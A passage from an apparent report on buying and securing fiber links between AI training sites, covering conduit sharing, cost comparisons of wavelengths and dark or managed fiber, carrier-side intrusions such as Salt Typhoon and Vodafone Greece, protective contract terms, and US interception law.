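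On the other hand, the map covered only 20 providers. It showed 18 of them between Portland and Seattle, and the researchers found signs of another 13 when they traced real internet traffic. The map is 11 years old, and carriers have built new routes since, but old conduits rarely go out of use. Mergers have also reduced the number of independent sellers. Level 3 and CenturyLink, two of the 20 providers, are now both part of Lumen.

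The example link would probably pass through several shared conduits. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) gives the median length of a conduit on the InterTubes map as 167 km. At that length, the 1,100 km link would run through about seven conduits, and if it were typical, six of them would hold at least one other provider's fiber.

Sharing brings more crews to the same duct and can defeat the purpose of a backup, though it does not by itself let a neighbor read the lab's traffic. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, propose an index of how much two paths overlap: the physical resources they share divided by all the resources either path uses, with more weight on the more hazardous ones. If two 1,100 km paths share 150 km of trench, and every kilometer is equally risky, the index is 150 divided by 2,050, or about 7%. A single cut anywhere in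 those 150 km would still stop both paths. A buyer should therefore ask where the paths meet as well as how much they overlap.

Customers can rarely calculate the index themselves because carriers keep the necessary maps private. Sahoo and Acharya instead used public data to compare the buildings where 47 network operators list equipment. They found that a typical pair of operators from the same region shared some buildings, while a typical pair from different regions shared none. A shared building gives the buyer a reason to ask whether two particular paths both run through it, though it does not prove that they do.

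### What the cost studies found

*Choosing the Right Optical Transport for the AI Era* (2026), by Peter Fetterolf of the consultancy ACG Research, compares the cost of Lumen's wavelengths, dark fiber and managed fiber. Fetterolf modeled a 422-mile link between San Jose and Los Angeles and a 5,995-mile ring joining Chicago, San Francisco and Dallas, with capacities from 400 Gb/s to 60 Tb/s that stayed constant over time.

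| | Regional link, 5 years | Ring, 5 years | Ring, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity below which wavelengths are cheapest | About 5 Tb/s | About 20 Tb/s | About 20 Tb/s |
| Most that managed fiber saves over dark fiber | 30% | 9% | 13% |

Above those capacities, managed fiber was cheapest. The five-year figures assume a monthly lease for the dark fiber, and the 15-year figures assume an IRU with yearly maintenance.

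The threshold depends on distance because fiber costs more on a longer route but not much more at higher capacity, whereas the cost of wavelengths rises mostly with capacity. On the regional link, the threshold of 5 Tb/s equals 12.5 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s, so managed fiber costs about as much as 12 or 13 wavelengths. On the ring, it costs about as much as 50. A buyer can apply the same test to real quotes by dividing the monthly cost of managed fiber, including equipment, by the average monthly price of a wavelength. If the lab needs more wavelengths than the result, managed fiber is cheaper.

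Dark fiber was never the cheapest option, largely because Fetterolf assumed that its owner must run a control room around the clock for $200,000 a month, or $12 million over five years. His five-year chart for the ring goes up to $140 million, so managed fiber's 9% saving is at most $12.6 million, only slightly more than the cost of the control room. Over 15 years, the control room costs $36 million and the saving is at most $39 million. A lab that already runs a control room for other links would therefore pay roughly the same for dark fiber as for managed fiber. Fetterolf also expects the two to cost about the same for large operators.

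The regional chart reaches only $14 million. If that includes the whole cost of a control room, at most $2 million over five years would remain for the fiber, huts and equipment, which seems too little for 422 miles. Perhaps Fetterolf charged only part of the control room to this link. The 5 Tb/s threshold does not depend on this, because neither wavelengths nor managed fiber requires the customer to run a control room.

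Lumen says it "partnered" with ACG to build the models, but neither company states who paid for the study. The paper covers no other carrier and ends with an invitation for readers to contact their Lumen team. Lumen sells all three services, so it has no obvious reason to make any of them look bad. Still, a buyer cannot assume that the thresholds hold at another carrier's prices.

An earlier study by the same analyst, Fetterolf's *Comparing Total Cost of Ownership for Dark Fiber* (2025), ranked the options differently. It modeled three-site networks over three years, with capacities up to 1.6 Tb/s. Dark fiber did best on short links. With an average of 500 km between sites, it cost 19% more than wavelengths once capacity passed 400 Gb/s but 14% less once capacity passed 800 Gb/s. The Lumen study found wavelengths cheaper up to 5 Tb/s on a 679 km link.

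The longer distance explains some of the difference, and the equipment may explain more. The 2025 study assumed that customers plug optical modules directly into their routers, which is cheaper than buying separate transponders. Cisco sells these modules and hosts the study on its website, and the study recommends Cisco's version by name. The study includes operating costs but gives no figure for a control room. At the Lumen study's rate, a control room would cost $7.2 million over three years, which could easily exceed a 14% saving on a small network.

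### Costs on the example link

The example link is 684 miles long, between Fetterolf's two cases but much closer to the regional one. If the threshold rises in proportion to distance, wavelengths would be cheapest on this link up to about 6 Tb/s. The ring is hard to compare with a single link because it joins three cities. Using its average side of about 2,000 miles instead of its full length gives about 8 Tb/s, and both figures are only rough guides.

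At 400 Gb/s, the lab should buy a wavelength. That capacity is far below the threshold in both of Fetterolf's cases, and paying for dedicated strands and 13 huts to carry a single wavelength would make little sense. In the 2025 study, wavelengths also beat dark fiber at this capacity, even over 500 km. A lab might still pay for its own strands to keep carrier staff away from the optics, but it should count the extra cost as a security expense.

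At 20 Tb/s, four times the regional threshold, managed fiber is probably cheapest. Using wavelengths instead would mean renting 50 of them. Dark fiber would cost about the same as managed fiber if the lab already had a control room, and up to $12 million more over five years if it did not. In return, the lab's own staff would run every amplifier and transponder. Fetterolf writes that managed fiber offers the same "architectural control" as dark fiber. This may be true of planning capacity, but the carrier still operates the equipment.

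The choice is less clear for a lab whose needs fall in between. A trillion-parameter model that synchronizes at every five-second step needs about 8 Tb/s, close to the estimated threshold, so a lab training one should get quotes for both services. Fetterolf's models hold capacity constant, but a lab that expects to double its traffic within two years may do better with fiber from the start, because the lab can add capacity without leasing more strands.

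### What large buyers do

The largest companies buy dark fiber even when they have enormous networks. On July 24, 2026, Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, told investors that Google had agreed to pay "well in excess of a billion dollars" for dark fiber to connect its data centers. He expected to announce more deals, worth several billion dollars in total, by the end of the year. Telecompaper's *Verizon wins USD 1 billion dark fibre connectivity contract with Google* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the Google deal.

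Google already had more than two million miles of lit fiber, according to commentary by Sebastian Barros in IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026). That figure is presumably total strand length rather than route length. Barros writes that Verizon will build new routes only where it can't use existing fiber, and that it can supply fiber dark or with managed equipment.

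The deal is hard to compare with other offers because the companies left out most of the terms. BTW Media notes that they did not publish the deal's duration, the route miles, the number of strands or the delivery schedule. They also did not specify who would run which equipment. Verizon keeps ownership of the fiber. According to Fierce Network, the analyst David Barden told clients he was unsure whether Verizon would build new routes or resell existing capacity. The difference affects security as well as profits, since existing cables may run through ducts that several other carriers use.

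Verizon is building new long-distance routes for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which also buys from Lumen, Zayo and AT&T, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways*. Buying from four carriers gives AWS some protection if one fails or raises its prices, but it protects against cable cuts only where the routes are physically separate.

A smaller lab may have trouble buying dark fiber. Zayo's *The AI Bandwidth Gap Is Here* reports that the largest cloud companies and other carriers make 95% of long-distance dark fiber purchases, and that demand doubled between 2024 and 2025. These figures are one carrier's sales data and do not prove a shortage, since smaller companies may prefer wavelengths. But some customers now order as many strands as Zayo has on an average route, so large orders can use up a route quickly. A lab that needs only one pair must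 still find free strands on every segment between its sites and space in the huts, so one full segment can block the purchase.

Managed fiber also needs dedicated strands, so it doesn't solve a shortage of them. A lab that can't find strands could order many wavelengths at a higher price, if the carrier has enough free, or rent sites that a cloud provider has already linked. It could also switch to DiLoCo, so that a single wavelength could carry the regular traffic of even a trillion-parameter model.

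## Limiting what carrier staff and intruders in the carrier can do

Whichever service a lab buys, people it does not employ will have access to the link. On dark fiber, the carrier's staff have to travel to the cable or a hut to do anything. On managed fiber and wavelengths, some of them can also control the equipment remotely, and so can a hacker who steals their passwords. Chinese state hackers have broken into several of the carriers that sell these services, so a lab needs protections that still work when intruders are inside the carrier.

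### Who has access

Repair and splicing crews open the cable and can then touch every strand in it. Hut technicians replace parts and maintain power and cooling. They can usually plug a laptop directly into an amplifier, and many amplifiers have a monitoring port that outputs a small share of the light for testing. Both groups often work for subcontractors, and the lab may not know which ones.

Other people work far from the route. Control-room engineers watch for faults and change equipment settings. Equipment makers may also log in remotely to diagnose problems or install software. Large carriers usually also have a small unit that carries out interception orders in secret, so the customer and most of the carrier's staff may not know what it is doing.

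The table shows what carrier staff and intruders can do if the lab encrypts everything at its own sites and holds the keys. "Field staff" means repair crews and hut technicians, including subcontractors.

| Kind of link | Who can reach the glass | Who can copy or reroute the signal remotely | Who can read packet headers | Who can cut service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own cable | Lab's field contractors | Lab only | Lab only | Field contractors, on site |
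| Dark fiber | Carrier's field staff | Lab only | Lab only | Field staff, on site |
| Managed fiber | Carrier's field staff | Carrier's control room; equipment vendor | Lab only | Field staff, on site; control room and vendor, remotely |
| Wavelength service | Carrier's field staff | Carrier's control room; equipment vendor | Lab only | Field staff, on site; control room and vendor, remotely |
| Cloud backbone | Field staff of the cloud provider and its carriers | Control rooms and vendors of the companies that run the optics and routers | Cloud provider's network engineers | All of these |
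| IP transit | Field staff of every network on the path | Engineers and interception units of every network on the path | The same engineers and units | All of these |

Outside repair crews can reach the fiber on every kind of link. A lab that owns its cable can at least choose the contractors, while a lab that buys IP transit may not know which companies employ the crews.

Unlike with managed fiber, the carrier can't control a dark fiber link remotely, because it has no working equipment in the path. The lab's engineers run the amplifiers, even though these are in the carrier's huts. The lab can lose this advantage if it lets its own equipment vendor log in at any time.

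With managed fiber, the carrier's engineers hold the passwords to the amplifiers and multiplexers, even if the lab bought this equipment. They can turn off a laser or, if the route has optical switches, send the light along a different path.

Copying the light remotely is harder than cutting it off, because it requires a switch that can send the same signal in two directions at once. Some switches can do this because carriers use the feature to keep a backup path ready. If the line has only amplifiers, someone has to visit a hut and attach a receiver. A buyer of managed fiber should therefore ask where the optical switches are. Wavelengths generally pass through more switches than managed fiber does, since the carrier has to sort the traffic of many customers.

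The entries for packet headers depend on the kind of encryption. An encryptor on a private circuit can scramble the whole stream, including the addresses. Some leave the Ethernet addresses readable, but these reveal little more than which two machines are at the ends. On a routed network, each packet needs a readable destination address, so the usual method, IPsec, encrypts the original packet and adds a new header. Anyone who controls a router on the path can see which two encryptors are communicating and how much they send. Without encryption, anyone who can copy the signal can read all of it.

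Interception units appear only in the last row because carriers have ready-made systems for copying calls and packets. To copy traffic from an optical link, the unit would probably need help from the control room or field staff.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of hackers who work for the Chinese state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), news outlets first reported in early October 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered American carriers. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government and politics), and copied information covered by court-ordered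 requests from law enforcement.

That statement named no carriers. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop in *Top FBI cyber official* that there were nine American telecommunications victims. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, lists Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among them. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream. Amazon's cloud division buys from Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, so even one of the largest customers relies on affected carriers.

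The best account of the method is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that agencies from 12 other countries joined. It covers activity since at least 2021 that only partly overlaps with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon. The intruders mainly targeted carriers' large backbone routers and the edge routers where customers connect.

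The intruders seldom needed sophisticated methods to get in. The agencies had seen them use only publicly known flaws, including one in Cisco software that let them create an administrator account without logging in. In many cases, it is still unclear how the intruders first got in, which the agencies call a critical gap in their information.

Once they controlled a router, the intruders added their own addresses to its list of permitted addresses and opened extra ports for remote login. They recorded traffic between the router and the server that checks administrators' passwords. In at least one case, the router's settings held the key to that traffic in an easily reversible form, so the intruders could have read the passwords and used them to enter more equipment. They also cleared logs or turned logging off.

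The intruders copied packets belonging to particular customers of internet providers, using router troubleshooting features that record traffic or send a duplicate of it elsewhere. They also entered other networks through private connections between carriers, or between a carrier and its customer. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the group may attack an edge device regardless of who owns it, so a lab's own router could be a target just because it connects to a network the group wants to reach. The group also targets carriers' network diagrams and equipment lists, which an intruder could use to identify a lab's circuits.

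The evidence about interception systems is weaker than many accounts suggest. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) relays press reports that the hackers got into Verizon, AT&T and Lumen through the systems carriers must maintain for lawful wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed only that the hackers copied some information connected with court orders, which could have come from an interception system or from a database of requests. It remains unconfirmed whether the hackers controlled an interception system or started their own wiretaps.

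A former official, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the hackers used SS7, an old signaling system for telephone networks, in some early reconnaissance. That official and another anonymous official said the hackers did not get into the carriers that way. This matters little here because fiber links between training sites don't use SS7.

None of this evidence shows that the hackers reached the optical transport systems (amplifiers, transponders and optical switches) that carry private links. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the copying of Ethernet frames and packets, which happens in switches and routers. It is unclear whether investigators also examined the optical equipment. If a carrier uses one login system for its routers and optical equipment, a password stolen from a router administrator might also give access to an amplifier. It would be reasonable to treat carrier-managed optical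 equipment as exposed to the same kind of attack, though nobody has shown publicly that one has happened.

### Whether the intruders are gone

In December 2024, officials confirmed that the hackers still had access and that the full extent of the intrusions was unknown, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). By the following spring, industry representatives said the carriers had removed the hackers. People familiar with the investigations were not convinced, as the interviewer noted in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025).

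In an interview with CyberScoop around mid-2025, Leatherman described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant", unable to move from where they were, meaning that they had stopped collecting information but were still in the networks. He added that access used for spying can also be used for sabotage, which for a training link would mean an outage.

In February 2026, another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026). He was referring to the group and Chinese intelligence in general, so his remark does not prove that hackers were still inside any particular American carrier. Starks reported in September that federal officials had continued to warn about the group (*Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, 2026).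 As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that all the carriers have removed the intruders.

An intruder can cross from one company's network to another's. In late 2024, T-Mobile reported that attackers had tried to enter its systems from a connected wireline provider's network. T-Mobile cut the connection because it believed the provider was compromised. Jeff Simon, T-Mobile's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that his team found the attackers within days of their first activity. SC Media reports that Simon and three colleagues physically cut a cable in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, to get them out.

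T-Mobile first said it could not tell whether the attackers were Salt Typhoon. In a new security report, it attributes the attempt to the group and says the attackers impersonated a trusted edge router, according to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026). TeleSemana notes that the report has too little technical detail for outsiders to check this. Whoever was responsible, a lab faces a similar risk if its carrier manages equipment inside a training site, because the management connection could become a way into the lab's network unless the lab isolates it.

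### Vodafone Greece

In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the interception function in Vodafone's network in Greece and tapped about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis described the operation in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007.

Vodafone's Ericsson telephone switches came with software that could copy calls for lawful interception. Vodafone had not bought the separate program its staff would have used to enter and record authorized wiretaps. The intruders put their own software on four switches and used it to turn on the copying function directly. For each call to or from a chosen phone, the switch sent a copy of the conversation to a prepaid phone. The intruders' software hid itself from the switch's list of programs and could turn off logs and alarms.

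The intrusion had gone unnoticed for months when, in January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the unauthorized software in early March. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. The company later wiped access logs during a server upgrade and destroyed its visitor books after the normal six months. Nobody has proved who was responsible or whether an insider helped.

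The same attack would not work on a training link, because an optical amplifier has no function for copying telephone calls. The failure of the records is more relevant. The intruders controlled the machines that produced the logs, so a carrier could have honestly told a customer that its logs showed no wiretaps.

### What the buyer can do at its own sites

First, the lab should own the equipment at each end. On dark fiber it has to do this anyway. With managed fiber or wavelengths, it can put its own encryptor in front of the carrier's equipment and connect the two only through the port that carries encrypted data. The carrier's equipment should be in a separate locked room or cage, so that visiting technicians don't need to enter the rest of the site.

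The lab's equipment will detect lost light, transmission errors and changes in delay, but it cannot show whether someone has copied the signal partway along the route. Owning the equipment also does little good if the lab neglects it. The lab has to install security updates quickly and block administrative logins from the carrier's side, since Salt Typhoon usually got in through known flaws.

The lab should also generate the encryption keys and manage the encryptors itself. Some carriers let customers set the keys through a website while the carrier runs the encryptors, but an intruder in the carrier could still tamper with those machines. The encryptors can detect altered traffic but not copied traffic, so the lab cannot rely on an alarm to know when to change keys.

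### Huts and visits

A lab that owns its amplifiers can keep them in locked cabinets with door sensors and cameras watching the cabinets. On the example link, that means equipping 13 huts. The alarms should go directly to the lab's control room, because someone inside the carrier could suppress an alarm that goes only to the carrier. With managed fiber, the lab can ask for the same arrangement, though the carrier's technicians will need keys. A wavelength customer shares the equipment with other customers, so it is unlikely to get its own lock.

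A door sensor detects an unexpected visit, but it does not show what an authorized technician did after opening the cabinet, and it does not protect the 80 km of cable between one hut and the next. Measuring the light level helps only a little to detect a tap, because a device that diverts 1% of the light reduces the signal by about 0.04 decibels, which is easy to miss among normal variations. Even diverting 10% reduces it by less than half a decibel. Connecting a receiver to an amplifier's existing monitoring port may not change the signal at all, which is a good reason to lock the cabinet.

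Cutting a strand to insert a device is easier to see because it briefly interrupts the signal. The lab should record even the shortest interruptions and ask the carrier to match each one with a known fault or job. An intruder could still escape notice by inserting the device during a genuine outage.

Large buildings on the route need a separate check because many companies may rent space there. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite government restrictions. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, though this does not prove that the carrier helped the hackers. The lab should ask who the other tenants are and who can open the panels where cables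 connect, although renting a nearby rack does not by itself give a tenant access to the lab's fiber.

For planned work, the contract can require advance notice and let the lab send an escort. Repairs are more difficult because the middle of the example link is 550 km from either site, or about six hours by van, and a crew should not wait that long for an escort before fixing a broken cable. A workable clause would let the crew start at once but require the names of the people present, photographs of the splice before and after, and new measurements of the strand. An escort can notice an extra device or an unexplained splice only if they know what a normal splice looks like.

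The carrier should also keep a log of who entered each hut, when and for which job. The lab should receive copies at least once a month and keep them for the whole contract, because the carrier's copies may disappear, as Vodafone's visitor books did. The lab can use the log to find unexplained visits or people who were on the route unusually often, but not to identify anyone who borrowed a colleague's badge or entered without one.

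The clause on subcontractors should require notice before a new company starts work and give the lab a right to object. It should also bind subcontractors to the same rules as the carrier on logs, escorts and breach reports. Otherwise, those rules might not cover the crews who do the work. The lab would learn from the notice which companies are involved, but not whether a particular employee is trustworthy.

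### Remote management

On dark fiber, the lab can set its own rules for remote access. With managed fiber, it has to negotiate them, and these may be the most valuable terms in the contract:

- Engineers use individual accounts and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, as well as a password.
- The management network has no connection to the public internet or the lab's own network.
- The equipment vendor's access stays off until the carrier opens it for a particular job.
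- Changes to the route, or to any switch that could duplicate the signal, need the lab's approval except in an emergency.
- The equipment sends its logs to the lab immediately, and the carrier's administrators cannot delete the lab's copies.

A wavelength customer will probably get only part of this, since the same machines serve other customers.

Immediate copies of the logs would help against the kind of intruder that NSA, CISA and FBI describe, who clears the logs after entering. The copies would show a login at an odd hour or the moment when logging stopped. The agencies also recommend comparing each machine's settings with the last approved version, and a lab could ask for read-only access to do this itself. Neither check is reliable if the intruder has altered the machine's software, because the machine may report false information, as Vodafone's switches did.

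Stricter controls also slow repairs. If two companies must approve every change, a fault at night will take longer to fix. The delay matters most to a lab whose sites exchange updates at every training step.

### Deadlines for reporting breaches

The contract should set a short deadline for the carrier to report a breach, and 24 hours after the first serious suspicion is a reasonable opening request. The definition of a breach matters as much as the deadline, because a carrier may decide it has nothing to report if it finds no evidence that anyone touched the lab's traffic. The clause should cover any intrusion into the systems that manage the link, the carrier's interception systems, or any subcontractor or vendor with access.

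Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when the carrier notices a breach. The activity described in the 2025 advisory began by 2021, but the public did not hear of the intrusions at American carriers until late 2024. A reporting clause would not have protected customers in the years before the carriers discovered the intrusions.

Early notice can also make it harder to remove the intruders. NSA, CISA and FBI advise victims to learn how far the intruders have spread and then, where possible, remove them everywhere at once, because a partial response may warn them. The intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. The carrier should therefore notify only one or two named people at the lab, by telephone or in person, and those people should not tell anyone else. A government may also ask or order the carrier to delay notice,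 and the contract may not prevent that delay.

After a warning, the lab can move its traffic to another carrier, change its keys or pause the exchange. If the lab has controlled the encryptors and keys itself throughout, it may be able to keep training while it investigates.

### Whether a carrier will allow an audit

Many of these terms give the buyer little protection if it cannot check that the carrier follows them, and carriers rarely let customers inspect their networks. They have some good reasons, since an inspection could expose other customers' circuits or weaknesses in the network. Recent experience suggests that a buyer should not expect much access.

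After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, AT&T and Verizon hired the security firm Mandiant to assess their networks. Both companies said the results supported their claims that they had contained the threat, but they refused to release the reports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert’s Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*. Senator Maria Cantwell (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the carriers also appeared to have stopped Mandiant from giving her the reports. The refusal does not show that the carriers' networks are insecure, but an ordinary customer has little chance of getting assessments that a senator on the responsible committee could not get.

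Government findings can be just as hard to obtain. CISA commissioned a report in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications networks, then kept it from the public for four years. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission it, told Bloomberg that his superiors feared damaging relations with the industry. CISA said it had not acted on the recommendations because the report lacked the information needed to verify its technical claims. The industry group CTIA said the report contained no new findings that affected US network security.

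A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced in September 2026 could eventually help. As Starks describes it, a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies would write security practices for carriers within 18 months of passage, and independent assessors could certify the companies that followed them. Both the practices and the certification would be voluntary, so a buyer might still have to require certification in the contract.

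A company spending a billion dollars on fiber can probably negotiate inspections that a lab renting one wavelength cannot. A smaller lab may do better with narrow requests, such as logs for its own cabinets and a list of the people who can log in to its circuit. These reveal little about anyone else, so a carrier has less reason to refuse them than a general audit.

If the carrier refuses even these, the lab should spend its money on its own encryptors, keys and alarms, and on a second path from another company, because it can check these without the carrier's help. Dark fiber may then be worth a higher price than managed fiber, because it removes remote access that the lab cannot inspect.

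## Working out which United States interception orders reach the link

A carrier may also have to give the United States government access to a link, usually without telling the customer. It probably has no duty to install interception equipment on a private circuit between two training sites before an order arrives, but a court can order almost anyone who can reach the circuit to help tap it. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the carrier can supply only ciphertext, so a government that wants the content has to go to the lab, or to someone else who can obtain the keys.

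### The duty to prepare for wiretaps

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, after the FBI complained that digital telephone systems were making wiretaps harder. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* mainly requires a telecommunications carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications, intercept them as they pass and deliver them to the government without the subscriber noticing. The carrier must also be able to supply the origin and destination of each communication. The government cannot require a particular design or stop a carrier from adopting a new service.

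The police cannot switch on an interception on a carrier's premises unless one of the carrier's employees takes part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). At least one person at the carrier should therefore know about each wiretap, unless someone misuses the equipment, as the intruders at Vodafone Greece did.

CALEA applies only to telecommunications carriers. The U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* includes in that term companies that transmit or switch communications "as a common carrier for hire". Roughly, a common carrier offers its service to the public on general terms, while a company that picks its customers and negotiates each contract is usually a private carrier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can add services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service.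 In 1999, the FCC's list included resellers and any electric utility that sells telecommunications to the public, so a power company with spare fiber may count as a carrier. The Act does not cover information services, such as storing or processing data for customers.

The Act exempts even a telecommunications carrier's equipment and services if they support the "transport or switching of communications for private networks". It also exempts equipment whose only purpose is to connect carriers to each other. The Act does not define a private network, so it is arguable whether the exemption covers a mostly private network that connects to the internet at some point.

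That argument came before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The FCC had ruled in 2005 that CALEA covered companies providing broadband internet access. In a footnote, it said that networks connecting only their own members appeared to be private. But if such a network connects to the internet, CALEA covers whoever provides the facilities that "support the connection". The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, feared that the FCC could use the word "support" to extend CALEA to a whole campus network.

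The judges upheld the FCC's ruling two to one. The majority called the fear about campus networks premature, because the ruling expressly excluded private networks and anyone harmed by a broader interpretation could sue later. They therefore did not decide how much of a private network the duty could cover.

Judge Harry Edwards dissented, arguing that internet access is itself an information service, so Congress had exempted it. The majority had deferred to the FCC's interpretation under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Older rulings based on the doctrine still stand, but a court hearing a new dispute might give the FCC less deference. The FCC could still point out that Congress expressly gave it the power to add services.

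### Dark fiber, wavelengths and IP transit under CALEA

No court or regulator appears to have applied CALEA to a link between AI training sites, so the answers in this table are only interpretations of the statute and the FCC's 2005 ruling.

| Service | Must the carrier build in interception? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber | Probably not | Whether leasing unlit strands can ever make a company a carrier under CALEA |
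| Managed fiber or wavelength | Probably not, if the circuit joins only the lab's own sites | How much of the circuit CALEA covers if the lab's network also connects to the internet |
| Cloud backbone | Probably not | Whether selling transport to customers makes a cloud provider a carrier |
| IP transit | Probably, for the carrier that connects the lab to the internet | Whether networks farther along the path are exempt because they only connect carriers |

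Dark fiber is the easiest case, because the carrier neither transmits nor switches anything on the lab's strands. Sellers also tend to negotiate dark fiber contracts one by one, which is evidence that they aren't acting as common carriers. In *Southwestern Bell Telephone v. FCC* (1994), a case that did not involve CALEA, the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's reasoning that filing individual dark fiber contracts with the agency was enough to show that telephone companies had offered the fiber as common carriers.

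A wavelength carrier transmits the lab's signal and may sell to the public on standard terms, so it would have to rely on the private-network exemption. The exemption seems to fit a circuit that carries only traffic between training sites. The lab's front-end network is different because it serves users over the internet. A lab can strengthen the claim to the exemption by keeping internet traffic off the training circuit.

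An IP transit carrier sells a connection to the internet, the kind of service the FCC covered in 2005. Buyers should assume that this carrier can copy their packets on request. Other networks on the path, which the lab cannot choose, may also be able to do so.

An exemption has limited value to a lab. It means the carrier does not have to install a ready-made system for copying traffic, a system that intruders could misuse. But the carrier may install one anyway, and a court can still order a tap.

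### Buying encryption from the carrier

Under CALEA, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's traffic unless it provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". Carriers sell encrypted wavelengths in several forms, and the form a lab buys can determine whether the carrier has to decrypt its traffic.

A carrier that supplies the encryptors and generates the keys meets both conditions, while one that only carries traffic already encrypted by the lab's own equipment meets neither. The answer is less clear when the carrier runs the encryptors but the customer sets the keys through a website. The carrier has provided the encryption, so the answer depends on whether it possesses the keys. They may pass through the carrier's servers or sit in its backups, and an engineer who can log in to the encryptor may be able to export or replace them. No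 court seems to have ruled on such a service. A lab considering one should ask for a technical explanation of why the carrier cannot get the keys, since a promise not to look at them would not help once an order arrives.

This clause limits only what CALEA requires. A carrier whose circuit is exempt from CALEA may still get an order under another law to supply information it holds, perhaps including keys. The nearest well-known case involved Lavabit, an encrypted email service. In 2013, during an FBI investigation of one user, a court ordered Lavabit to hand over the keys that protected all users' connections to its servers. Lavabit's owner delayed, then shut the service down. In 2014, a federal appeals court upheld the penalties for contempt but did not decide whether the law allows such a demand, because Lavabit had not properly raised the argument earlier.

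The same uncertainty applies to a lab that holds its own keys. A court can still reach the traffic, but because the lab holds the keys, it will probably see the order and be able to have its own lawyers contest it.

### Orders to help with a wiretap

The government's power to wiretap comes from the Wiretap Act of 1968 for criminal investigations and from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) for foreign intelligence. CALEA does not expand that power, as the D.C. Circuit noted.

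Before approving a wiretap under the Wiretap Act, a judge must find probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit one of the crimes the Act covers, and that the wiretap will pick up communications about that crime. If the government asks, the judge also orders a communications provider, landlord, custodian or other person to supply the information, facilities and technical help needed for the interception. The government pays the reasonable expenses of providing this help. An order lasts up to 30 days, but a judge can extend it.

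Title I of FISA has a similar clause, which also names landlords and custodians. Under Title I, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the place or facility under surveillance. The standard is stricter for a "US person", a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, explained in Senate testimony (Goitein (2026)) that a US person counts as an agent of a foreign power only if they are potentially involved in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism.

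Neither law limits assistance to companies that CALEA covers. On the example link, a court could order the carrier to attach a receiver to an amplifier's monitoring port, a landlord to let government technicians into one of the 13 huts, or a repair contractor to help. Some of these companies may never have handled a wiretap order and may have no lawyer who knows how to check one.

Most investigations would gain little from tapping the training link, because it carries numbers exchanged between machines and, at 20 Tb/s, far too much traffic to record for long. Investigators who suspected an employee of selling model weights would learn more from that person's email. A wiretap is more likely on the front-end network, which carries users' conversations with the model and perhaps staff messages. Tapping the training link would be more useful if investigators suspected that someone was using it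 to move stolen weights, or if the lab itself were the target.

### Section 702 and who counts as a provider

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification describing their procedures, and the surveillance court could approve it for up to a year. The government then sent directives to "electronic communication service providers", which had to help. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2013, the figure was 89,138.

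Goitein describes two methods. In "downstream" collection, a provider hands over communications sent to or from a target's email address or similar identifier. In "upstream" collection, the government scans internet backbone traffic entering and leaving the country. Filters are supposed to remove purely domestic messages but miss some.

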